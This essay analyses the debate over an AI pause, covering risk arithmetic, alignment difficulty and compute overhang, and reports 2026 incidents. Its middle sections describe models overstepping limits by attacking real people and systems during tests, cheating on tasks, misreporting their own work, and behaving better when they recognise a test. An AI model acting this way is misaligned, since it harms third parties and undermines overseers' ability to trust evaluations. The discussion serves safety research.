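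That takes at least 17.2 months if the lab puts all its computing power into safety and research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate. If research is half as productive, the minimum doubles to about 34 months. But his scenario allows only 30 months for all of development, including a year of delay, before the lab uses up its lead over a rival. So two people could agree on the 75 percent and the length of the delay but disagree about whether the delay is enough. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

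Fast safety progress can also shorten the best delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculated how long people should wait before launching an AI far more capable than humans, if waiting makes the launch safer but some of them die in the meantime. In his model, launching at once is mostly best when the initial risk is low. At higher levels of risk, the best launch date is earlier if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls far enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If the risk is extremely high and there is almost no prospect of reducing it, however, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

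Pessimists about alignment can also place a *higher* value on time. Stein-Perlman said he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, probably because he was more pessimistic than Belrose about alignment and more optimistic that current research would help with powerful AI. That combination, which his pessimism alone would not have predicted, gives him a large *r* and a respectable *a*, the strongest case for a pause.

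Optimists can also hold two linked beliefs. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs, and that a fast takeoff was unlikely unless something like a pause caused it. Stein-Perlman had guessed that this kind of optimism might count against a pause. These beliefs make *r* small but could make *h* very large, since *h* can be more than 1. If a pause quadrupled a risk of 1.5 percent, *h* would be 3 and the pause would add 4.5 percentage points of risk. Such an optimist has a reason to fear a pause even if the calculation leaves out tyranny.

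### Putting a price on tyranny and delay

The formula uses one catastrophe as its unit of harm. Belrose called permanent global tyranny "itself an existential catastrophe", so a 35 percent chance of it can count as 35 points.

This is a value judgement, and people can reject it without disputing any of her predictions. Someone might think that permanent tyranny would be terrible but only half as bad as everyone dying. The same 35 percent chance would then count as a loss of 17.5 points. Subtracting that from the 20 points the pause gained in the earlier example gives a net gain of 2.5 points instead of a net loss of 15. Someone who thought permanent tyranny was worse than extinction would get a net loss of more than 15 points.

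The harm from delay depends even more on values. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those figures, the harm from a one-year delay is roughly 2.5 points, since about one person in forty would die while waiting. An older essay by Bostrom, which Greg Colbourn quoted in a comment on Belrose's essay, counted all the worthwhile lives the future might hold. By that count, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still have very different values of *c*, depending on whether they count people who don't exist yet.

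This makes Manheim's distinction between predictions and values less clear than he hoped, because some numbers that look like predictions also depend on values.

### How much benefit is enough

Even a pause that did more good than harm might not be justified. Belrose opened her essay by putting the burden of proof on those who wanted a moratorium. Since governments don't pause most new technologies, she argued, people should advocate a moratorium only if its benefits clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks. Elmore replied, "You could have stopped here. This is our crux."

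Another commenter, Florian Habermacher, thought it more reasonable to support a pause whenever its expected benefits even slightly outweighed its downsides, provided the estimates included the less obvious downsides. Barnett disagreed. He gave the example of a government adviser who calculates that censoring a particular professor would do slightly more good than harm. Barnett would still oppose the censorship, because such calculations often leave something out and a general rule against censorship is usually more reliable. He wanted a similar presumption against banning technologies based on abstract arguments.

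A burden of proof raises the break-even point. Suppose someone will support the mild pause described earlier, with a cost of 1 point and *a − h* of 0.2, only if it comes out at least 2 points ahead. They would need to put the alignment risk at 15 percent instead of 5. At a risk of 10 percent, they and Habermacher could agree on all four numbers and still take opposite sides. Yonatan Cale, another commenter, asked why the presumption should favour developers, since people don't usually create more intelligent life forms to live with either.

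## How hard the debaters thought alignment was

Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2 percent, while Bensinger thought future AI systems would probably kill everyone. GPT-4, the strongest model anyone could examine, was too weak to test what either expected of its successors, so they and their commenters argued about how training shapes a neural network and what GPT-4's good behaviour implied for later systems. Evidence from models released in 2026 bears on several of these arguments.

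### Belrose's white box argument

Belrose compared training an AI to raising a child. Parents can't see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing, and brain scans give only a blurry picture, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These crude methods work surprisingly well, since most people turn out reasonably decent. AI developers have a big advantage over parents because they can read and change all the weights in the network (the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other). In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose therefore called neural networks "white boxes".

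Training makes use of this access. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and run the network on some examples. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Together these effects make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats this many times:

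**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss**

Belrose argued that because this calculation covers the whole network, an AI can't hide anything from it. A child can resent its parents in secret, but if an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, she thought gradient descent would "almost surely" make the plan less likely. Her reason was that gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and planning to kill users doesn't improve the ratings people give an AI's answers.

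She also compared AI training to the brain's reward system, which adjusts neural circuits directly and so is a crude white box method. It reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to look after their children, using signals simple enough to fit in the genome. Developers can use much more sophisticated signals, so Belrose expected AIs to end up with the obvious values, the ones an anthropologist would attribute to them after watching their training. One commenter, Edoardo Pona, replied that the main reason most people aren't a threat to humanity is that they lack the ability, and that he would trust very few of them with a thousand times normal human abilities.

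Steven Byrnes objected to the term "white box". He compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and pointed out that researchers spend months working out what small parts of one do. Belrose answered that running gradient descent takes almost no resources and is sufficient for good-enough alignment. She led research at EleutherAI on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, but called it "icing on the cake". Byrnes replied that being easy to adjust is different from being easy to understand. He gave the examples of a black box with knobs on the outside, which can be adjusted without being understood, and an old thermostat with a broken dial, which is simple to understand but can't be adjusted.

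Byrnes was right about this, which leaves a gap in the argument. Gradient descent can adjust every weight, but only according to its effect on the loss. If a plan doesn't affect what the network does in training, training puts no direct pressure on the network to lose it. Belrose's appeal to simplicity partly fills this gap, because a plan that does nothing useful adds complexity. But in deceptive alignment the hidden goal is useful, because it leads the AI to behave as its trainers reward, just as the dishonest bookkeeper from the first section keeps honest accounts to get through audits. Stein-Perlman listed this possibility, an AI "playing the training game", among the likely ways for alignment to fail.

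The argument then depends on which goals are simplest. An AI might earn good ratings because it cares about everything its trainers care about. Or it might have a short, unrelated goal and work out that pleasing its trainers helps achieve that goal, which could be simpler. Evan Hubinger commented that essentially all his hope about the kinds of solutions networks favour came from their *not* having a true preference for simplicity. Belrose answered that she meant networks favour functions without rapid wiggles, rather than functions that are simple in the theoretical sense, where simplicity is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output. She was still researching how to describe this properly. Neither pointed to an experiment showing which goals are simple for a network in the relevant sense.

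Belrose's second objection was that Hubinger relied on "counting arguments", which treat an AI's inner goal as a random draw from a huge range of possibilities, most of them bad. Networks learn from human data and have strong tendencies of their own, so she saw no reason to treat their goals as random. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that those tendencies lead to honesty.

### Whether GPT-4 was already aligned

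Belrose thought alignment was going well in practice. Developers had turned unruly text predictors into helpful assistants using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. She wrote that once people stopped confusing alignment with resistance to jailbreaks, it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. She also worried that too much resistance to manipulation could backfire, citing Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had told a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

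Rafael Harth disagreed about what RLHF had achieved. He thought it made the AI play a nicer character without making it adopt its trainers' goals, and that rude characters had never been the problem. He added that most alignment thinkers had always expected AI to become good at working out what people want and still be dangerous.

Belrose asked what it would mean for an AI to "internalize" a goal. She thought it meant that the AI would keep pursuing the goal in new situations, so researchers could study it as a question of how well training generalises. Harth thought it meant pursuing the goal for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Belrose found this distinction unhelpful because nobody could measure it. Harth then asked what would happen if AI turned out to be dangerous for reasons that don't show up in current systems. She replied that without some basis for expecting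 a new kind of danger, "anyone can come up with any nonsense they like".

Tom McGrath, who had studied the inner workings of the game-playing program AlphaZero, suggested that researchers look for precursors of deception and ask whether AIs would deceive people clumsily and detectably before they could do it well. Joe Collman agreed that such demonstrations would be useful but was much more pessimistic about using them to prevent deception, because prevention requires having no blind spots.

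RobertM, a commenter, argued that only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI might have are compatible with human flourishing, so developers would need a specific reason to expect their AI to have one of them. Another commenter, titotal, replied that the same argument would prove ChatGPT impossible. Almost all possible settings of a network's weights produce gibberish, yet training finds the few that produce grammatical sentences. He also argued that because "murderbots are not efficient translators", training selects for good behaviour as well as ability.

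RobertM replied that the comparison fails because developers can observe capabilities from the outside. If a model writes grammatical sentences, it has learned grammar in every sense that matters, but two models with different goals can give the same answers throughout training. This is a good reply to titotal, but the original argument is still weak because the number of possible goals is little evidence of which ones training finds. Belrose pointed out that developers are trying hard to align these systems and that almost all the training data comes from humans and is "dripping with human values and concepts".

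RobertM also doubted that GPT-4 had the internal structure needed for it to make sense to ask about its real goals. If he was right, GPT-4's good behaviour was neither a success nor a failure of the kind of alignment he worried about. Aleksi Maunu thought nobody knew, because interpretability tools weren't good enough to tell. Chris Leong, taking a middle view, thought GPT-4 had absorbed more of people's unstated wishes than some of the old arguments predicted, but that this didn't mean the same techniques would work on much more powerful systems.

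The dispute extended to the history of the field. Belrose wrote that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had aged poorly because it mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI's values in by hand. Daniel Filan replied that one chapter is largely about AIs *learning* values, and that the book's core argument, in the chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, doesn't assume hand-written values. He conceded that this argument contains a lot of "could"s that don't necessarily add up to a high probability.

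Belrose then criticised the book's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. She said its defenders show that such combinations are possible, then act as if they had shown that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in the systems people build. I think Filan was right about the book, and Belrose was right that showing something is possible doesn't show that it will happen.

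### Barnett's argument about human values

Barnett started from a different old worry among pessimists, that human values are so complex and fragile that nobody could specify them for a machine without disastrous mistakes. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) wrote that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that when it let people down, it was usually because it couldn't do what they asked. He concluded that identifying human values had turned out to be relatively easy, perhaps as a side effect of making models more capable.

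Barnett recognized the obvious objection that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. His longer *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) opens by asking readers not to take him as saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected AIs not to *understand* human values. He made the narrower claim that if GPT-4 can reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones, developers have something close to a usable specification of human values, which people had once expected to be very hard to get. Developers still need an AI that acts on the specification, and the specification must hold up when a much more powerful system searches for ways to score well on it.

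Barnett argued that deceptive alignment is plausible only to the extent that an AI's motives generalise badly beyond its training. He saw no strong reason to expect its motives to generalise badly if its other properties generalise well. He also pointed out that people are mostly selfish because of how they evolved, whereas companies have a financial incentive to train AIs to be selfless, kind and patient. He wouldn't have been surprised if most advanced AIs ended up more ethical than the vast majority of humans. In the comments he wrote that AIs will probably be ethical "if we train them hard enough to be".

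One commenter replied that nobody had seen AI motives generalise well or badly, because current systems had no motives. The commenter added that people have never eliminated the gap between what they ask for and what they get, even when they delegate to other people.

Barnett was optimistic, but he doubted that companies could soon *prove* their AIs safe. This doubt came from the same worry about deception. He thought that without an "incredible breakthrough" in interpretability, an AI might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. Belrose had argued that the openness of neural networks was the reason to be optimistic. Barnett reached a similar conclusion while doubting that anyone could read a network's intentions, so his case depended much more on how well good behaviour in training would carry over.

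### Bensinger's case for pessimism

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger argued that humanity was "radically unprepared on a technical level". He said researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable or safe, and that once such systems existed, there would be very little time to work it out before the technology spread and caused human extinction. He wrote almost nothing about how training produces goals. He gave a fair bit of probability to AI reaching the dangerous level within five years, and quite a lot to its doing so within fifteen.

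He also didn't think it mattered much which company got there first, because a careful developer might avoid destroying the world with its own AI but still be unable to use that AI safely to stop everyone else's. It would then have helped no more than if it had shut down. This explains part of his disagreement with the optimists. Belrose's argument, if it works, shows that developers who use standard methods will probably get well-behaved AIs, but Bensinger thought safety required *every* developer to avoid disaster for as long as the technology kept spreading.

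In the discussion underneath, a defender of his view said that getting "a god to do exactly what you want" with current methods under extreme time pressure wasn't a workable plan. A critic who agreed the risk was large answered that nobody's forecasts justify near-certainty of doom, and that the best forecasters tend to laugh at such claims.

Bensinger referred readers to Yudkowsky for much of the underlying argument. In his own post, he mainly argues that engineers shouldn't build a machine that could kill everyone if they don't understand it. Someone can accept that without thinking disaster is more likely than not. To be as pessimistic as Bensinger, they would also need a reason to expect that building such a machine without understanding it would usually end badly, and he says little about that in the post.

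### A model that attacked real people during a test

The 2023 debaters could base their judgments only on chatbots. By 2026, developers and governments were testing models that could work through long tasks on their own, and one test went wrong in a way that is relevant to several of the debaters' claims.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models to block cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

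AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across several models, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

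A defender of Belrose could call this a mistake. She held that an assistant who falls for a con artist can still be aligned, and Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task it had been given. If it sincerely believed the maintainer was part of a simulation, it was wrong about the facts but meant no harm.

In a study for AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They ran the model in simulated copies of the original test, studied its reasoning, and asked it about the limits of its task. As in the incident, it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent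 in Mythos 5.

This weakens the "honest mistake" defence and supports Harth's and RobertM's warning that an AI can know what is right without acting on it. Mythos 5 could tell the researchers who would get hurt, so the failure wasn't in its understanding of human values, the part of alignment Barnett had considered surprisingly easy. Barnett's hope that good motives would carry over to new situations also looks weaker than it did when the evidence came from conversations with GPT-4.

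However, it isn't evidence of deceptive alignment as the debaters described it. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal it had been given, too hard and with too little regard for anyone else, and doesn't appear to have been biding its time to pursue a secret one. Gradient descent could easily produce this behavior without any error in the calculation. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and reckless shortcuts sometimes help it finish, the shortcuts reduce the loss. Belrose's claim that training removes murder plots depended on the plots being useless for getting good ratings, but a ruthless shortcut may be quite useful for that.

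Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission during Anthropic's own tests. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad motives. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and later found the fourth in a set the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

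The figure of 4 in 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is not a failure rate. The first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review. In most of the others, the model probably had no opportunity to attack anything real. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs under AISI's much more tempting conditions. Both results are compatible with a model that behaves well nearly all the time but badly in some unusual situations. Belrose and Barnett expected good generalisation to prevent this kind of failure.

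### Models that behave differently when tested

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why. Either training had improved the models, or the models were better at recognizing tests. The first explanation would support the optimists' belief that developers can correct problems as they appear. The second would mean that tests, the developers' main source of evidence, were becoming less reliable.

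A small experiment in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting and obvious way to cheat. Half the comparison used the plain task, and the other half added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring AI agents' behaviour.

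| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, even without the sentence telling it about the test, so it had apparently improved. Adding the sentence removed about four fifths of Fable 5.2's remaining cheating but hardly changed Fable 5.1's. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice thought some of those cases were grader errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming to have used numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. In those respects it seemed no more honest than Opus 5.5, and the big improvement was confined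 to recognisable traps.

The work took a couple of days, the table covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The extra sentence may also work simply as a hint that the tester doesn't want cheating. Still, the pessimists said a deceptively aligned AI would behave better under observation, and in 2023 there was little sign of this. Evidence is still missing for the other half of deceptive alignment, a goal that the good behaviour serves. An AI that behaves better when observed may have no plan beyond getting through the test.

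The results also partly answer McGrath's question about whether clumsy deception would come before skilled deception. Fable 5.2 misreported its own code in a way a careful reader could catch. That is encouraging for people who want to learn from early failures, but peralice nearly missed the false report, which is the sort of blind spot Collman had in mind.

### What researchers can see inside the models

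Belrose and Byrnes argued about whether anyone could easily read a network's internals. Byrnes compared a network to an undocumented program, but researchers can now read more of a network's internals than that comparison suggested. For each transcript in its behavioural audit, Anthropic has an investigator use interpretability tools to look for signs of particular internal states. A judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the state is connected to a concrete choice the model made.

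By this measure, the model behind Fable 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) complained that Anthropic said little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look slightly better than it is, much better, or possibly worse. Suppressing the internal signs of awareness and observing what the model does is one way to find out. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic using this method on an earlier model.

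Anthropic also wrote in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal states suggested it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. The model also didn't always say so when it suspected it was being tested.

These findings support half of Belrose's argument. Access to the weights lets researchers detect things that a model doesn't reveal in its output, which no parent can do with a child. But she had also claimed that gradient descent was enough for good-enough alignment and that interpretability was a bonus. Training left these models with reckless behaviour that they seem to have recognised as wrong, and researchers needed interpretability to discover that recognition. The worst kind of hidden goal may still be rare or absent, as she predicted, but she expected this because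 she thought training would reach everything in the model and correct it, and it evidently didn't.

### Anthropic's estimates of the remaining risk

The optimists can point to developers' overall results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, including how often it took risky actions on its own initiative, but less aligned than its more capable recent models. If greater ability always made alignment worse, the order would be reversed. This fits titotal's suggestion that training improves ability and behaviour together, although the doubt about test awareness applies to all these measurements.

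Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less danger. *Section 4a*, which summarises Anthropic's report on an earlier model, records that the company considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often, for example, but can do ten times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is five times as great. Belrose was mostly talking about how often AIs would go wrong, while Bensinger was thinking about what would happen when a very powerful one did.

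During 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These ratings apply to particular models with their existing safeguards, so they don't contradict Bensinger's forecast about smarter-than-human AI.

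Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues against the scenario that the 2023 pessimists feared most. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have unnoticed severe misalignment that shows up across most situations. Its four supporting arguments are each more cautious than that conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and a review of how the company trained these particular models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

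Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations of its analysis, that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger, in which case the reassuring record of today's models would be much weaker evidence about the next ones.

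## Compute overhang and the fear of a sudden jump

Belrose thought a pause would make sudden jumps in AI capability more likely. This concern was central to her case against the kind of pause she expected governments to adopt, and several people who disagreed with her about alignment took it seriously.

### How the backlog builds up

Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size. Chipmakers would keep designing better chips, since people also buy them for games, graphics and science, and data centres would keep installing them. Developers couldn't use the new chips for a bigger training run, so they would use them for other things until the ban ended. They could then skip straight to a model they would otherwise have reached through several intermediate ones, which nobody would have had the chance to study.

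Belrose's doubling time of two and a half years, which she based in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* on the record from 2006 to 2021, corresponds to this formula:

**gain in computing power per dollar = 2^(years of pause ÷ 2.5)**

This gives a gain of 15 percent after six months, a factor of 16 after ten years, and a factor of 256 after twenty years. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander made the same argument against a six-month pause, writing that AIs would progress "in one giant jump" when it ended, but a 15 percent gain isn't a giant jump.

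However, developers can also buy more chips. Aaron Scher, who contributed an essay to the debate week, estimated in 2023 that the world's stock of computing power would grow about fortyfold in ten years, counting both cheaper computation and higher spending. He made the estimate for another purpose and called it extremely uncertain, and his starting and final figures imply growth of more than a hundredfold. The largest training runs had been growing faster still. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* put the increase in computing power from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (early 2023) at a little under 64 times, or roughly fourfold a year.

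The table shows what each of these rates would add up to during a pause.

| What grows | Six months | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar (Belrose's rate) | 1.15 times | 2.3 times | 16 times |
| World stock of computing power (Scher's fortyfold) | 1.2 times | 3 times | 40 times |
| Largest training run (GPT-3 to GPT-4 rate) | 2 times | 64 times | 1 million times |

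The growth rate in the bottom row can't continue for ten years, because a single training run can't keep growing so much faster than the supply of chips. For a six-month pause, though, it is probably the best guide to what developers would have done without one. At that rate, the jump after six months would be one doubling of training compute, compared with about six doublings from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

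Belrose's factor of 16 after ten years is four doublings, or about two years of growth at the old rate. If only chips improved during a ten-year pause, the pause would end with about two years' worth of growth in computing power arriving at once. That is less alarming than a factor of 16 sounds, but it could still be dangerous, particularly if models were already close to dangerous when the pause began. Developers would also have to spend much more or use much better algorithms to get a much larger jump.

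The commenter thought a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, whereas Belrose's rate gives 2.3 times as much. The commenter started from a fourfold improvement between two generations of a consumer graphics card, measured on running models rather than training them, and assumed three more improvements of that size in three years. Belrose's rate is safer to use because it comes from a much longer record.

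### Why a jump might be worse than a steady climb

Belrose thought that "almost all the catastrophic misalignment risk" came from fast takeoffs. She saw discontinuity as a matter of degree, and even "kinda discontinuous" progress seemed significantly riskier to her than smooth progress.

Belrose's argument depends on fast takeoffs accounting for most of the risk. If they account for 90 percent of it, a pause that doubles their likelihood raises the total risk by 90 percent, and no amount of extra safety in the gradual cases can make up for that. If they account for only 30 percent, the same pause adds 30 percent, and halving the rest of the risk would more than compensate. A pessimist who expects gradual progress to end badly too can therefore accept everything Belrose says about chips and still want the pause.

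She also argued that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. One of her reasons was that a network's performance follows a power law in the computing power used to train it, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power. The power law also affects how much there is to fear from an overhang. Suppose every tenfold increase cuts a model's errors by a tenth. Sixteen times as much computing power would then cut them by about 12 percent. If that is a small improvement, the overhang isn't much of a danger. If it is a large one, diminishing returns don't offer much protection, and progress is gradual mainly because developers add computing power gradually.

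The second reading seems more likely. On the same assumption, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have reduced errors by only about 17 percent, but in practice it was a big step. That supports Belrose's worry about overhangs but weakens her argument that diminishing returns make fast takeoffs unlikely.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman asked how much better it is to spread two years' worth of progress over two years than to get it all at once at the end. He thought rushing through the capability levels just below very dangerous AI would be bad, because safety researchers are more productive when they have strong models and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Governments and auditors also adapt more easily to smooth progress. But he left open how much this was worth compared with having more time overall.

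### What the size of the jump depends on

Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on training causes rapid progress later only if developers are suddenly freed from it or find a way around it, and can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

He doubted that developers could catch up completely. If a model trained in 2018 with as much computing power as GPT-4 would have been far weaker than GPT-4, then developers need more than chips to make progress. They also learn from each training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a lab that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models bring in revenue, investors, researchers and data, all of which help build the next model, and AI tools speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this. In a comment on Belrose's essay, Stein-Perlman concluded that a pause does make a fast takeoff worse, but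 "not as much as we'd naively think".

**Spending** matters because developers can only scale up suddenly if they have money in reserve, and in 2023 they had plenty. Stein-Perlman wondered why nobody had done a billion-dollar training run and why the largest had only recently passed $10 million. He guessed that something other than money was holding developers back, such as sharply diminishing returns or the difficulty of getting a huge cluster of chips to work together. Scher cited a projection in which a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, about 600 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would cost $28 billion.

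The largest overhang in 2023 may have been money that developers could have spent but hadn't, and no pause had caused it. If a pause starts when developers are already spending as much as they can, any jump when it ends will come almost entirely from better chips. Spending has risen enormously since 2023, so less of this slack remains. The overhang argument is therefore weaker against a pause starting now than against one starting in 2023, although the jump after a pause now would start from much stronger models.

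Better algorithms could matter more than better chips. Larsen estimated that the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Over three years that is a factor of nearly 16, compared with 2.3 from better chips. Alexander thought a pause might slow algorithmic progress only "very slightly", because researchers could still test most ideas on smaller models. But Stein-Perlman noted that some improvements only show up at large scale. Researchers might not find those until the pause was over.

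Better algorithms don't pile up the way chips do, though, because a developer who finds a more efficient training method can use it immediately on a model below the limit. The best legal model then keeps improving during the pause, which leaves less progress for a sudden jump afterwards. Better hardware has a similar effect. Belrose pointed out that existing models do better work when they can try many ideas, compare them and check their answers, and that cheaper chips make this affordable. She rightly saw this as a weakness of any pause that left hardware alone, but it also reduces some of the build-up she was worried about.

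In Stein-Perlman's extreme case, governments set the limit just below the level of human-like general AI, and developers might then cross that level through better algorithms and heavier use of existing models while the pause is still in place. There would be no sudden jump from a backlog of training compute, but the pause would only have delayed the AI it was meant to prevent.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason to care about the balance between chips and algorithms. In this model, an explosive takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach with a lot of hardware and crude software, or with less hardware and better software. Crude software leaves more to improve, and an AI that can do research could make those improvements very quickly. Software efficiency is the largest overhang in the model and the one used up fastest.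 As a result, if takeoff comes soon, investing more in AI beforehand makes it significantly faster, which weakens the argument that continuing development keeps progress smooth.

A limit on training would not stop developers from running many more copies of an existing model. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but only about 8 to run, so the training cluster could run 1,250 copies. After ten years of hardware progress at Belrose's rate, the same money would pay for 20,000 copies.

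Ending the pause gradually would spread out the jump. Belrose accepted this but thought it couldn't solve the problem entirely, since the computing power available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. By her figures, if governments phased out a ten-year pause over five years, chips would improve by another factor of four, so developers' computing power per dollar would grow 64-fold over those five years. That means growing 2.3 times a year, compared with about 1.3 times normally. If spending didn't also rise sharply, this would be well below the fourfold annual growth that took OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

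Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause in such an orderly way. She expected the decision to become a culture war issue, and thought progress in countries outside the pause would increasingly pressure governments to end it quickly. Stein-Perlman listed more ways a limit could end suddenly. It might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, a new government might repeal it, or a rival's breakthrough might cause a panic like the one after Sputnik. He found a sudden end plausible but "far from inevitable", and advised anyone proposing a limit to decide in advance what should replace it. He suggested a ceiling that doubles every year, which would never release the whole backlog at once.

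### Looking for a precedent

If overhangs are common, other technologies should show them. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. He looked for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth, explained by better inputs, back to the old trend. He also checked technologies that governments had banned and later fully permitted. He didn't find a clear example, and the closest was the land speed record.

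A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested warships, which countries had limited by treaty between the world wars and then built so quickly that the number in existence doubled three times in about four years. Heninger found that the total tonnage of the US navy did seem to show an overhang, and perhaps Italy's did, but the other great powers' tonnage didn't, although several of them had signed the same treaties.

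This is some evidence against a general rule that paused technologies jump back to their old trend, but it is not strong evidence about AI, because a developer can turn money into a larger training run more directly than an engineer can turn it into a faster car. Stein-Perlman doubted that a really good analogue existed. The warship case is still worrying, because those countries abandoned their limits when they began to fear one another, and Belrose expected an AI pause to end the same way.

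### Would anyone lift the limits all at once?

Manheim agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but objected that "no-one is advocating that". Larsen thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that reduced the risk afterwards, and he didn't want one that ended with a return to "AI progress as usual". Under either proposal, a regulator could stop developers from using the whole backlog after the pause.

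This is a good answer to the claim that the proposals *include* a sudden jump, but a weaker one to Belrose's prediction that they would collapse. Within the week, Manheim wrote in his list of lessons in *Pause For Thought* that Barnett had persuaded him that a naive pause for a fixed period was more plausible than he had thought, and that he agreed with Barnett about how bad such a pause might be.

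Greg Colbourn, another commenter on Belrose's essay, argued that a serious pause would last until there was a global consensus that alignment was solved, so there would be no overhang to worry about. He asked when there had ever been an international treaty or moratorium with a fixed expiry date, implying that there had been none. There have been many. Manheim had cited the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT and START as encouraging examples, and all three produced agreements with fixed initial terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years before its members decided whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so a time limit needn't mean a sudden end.

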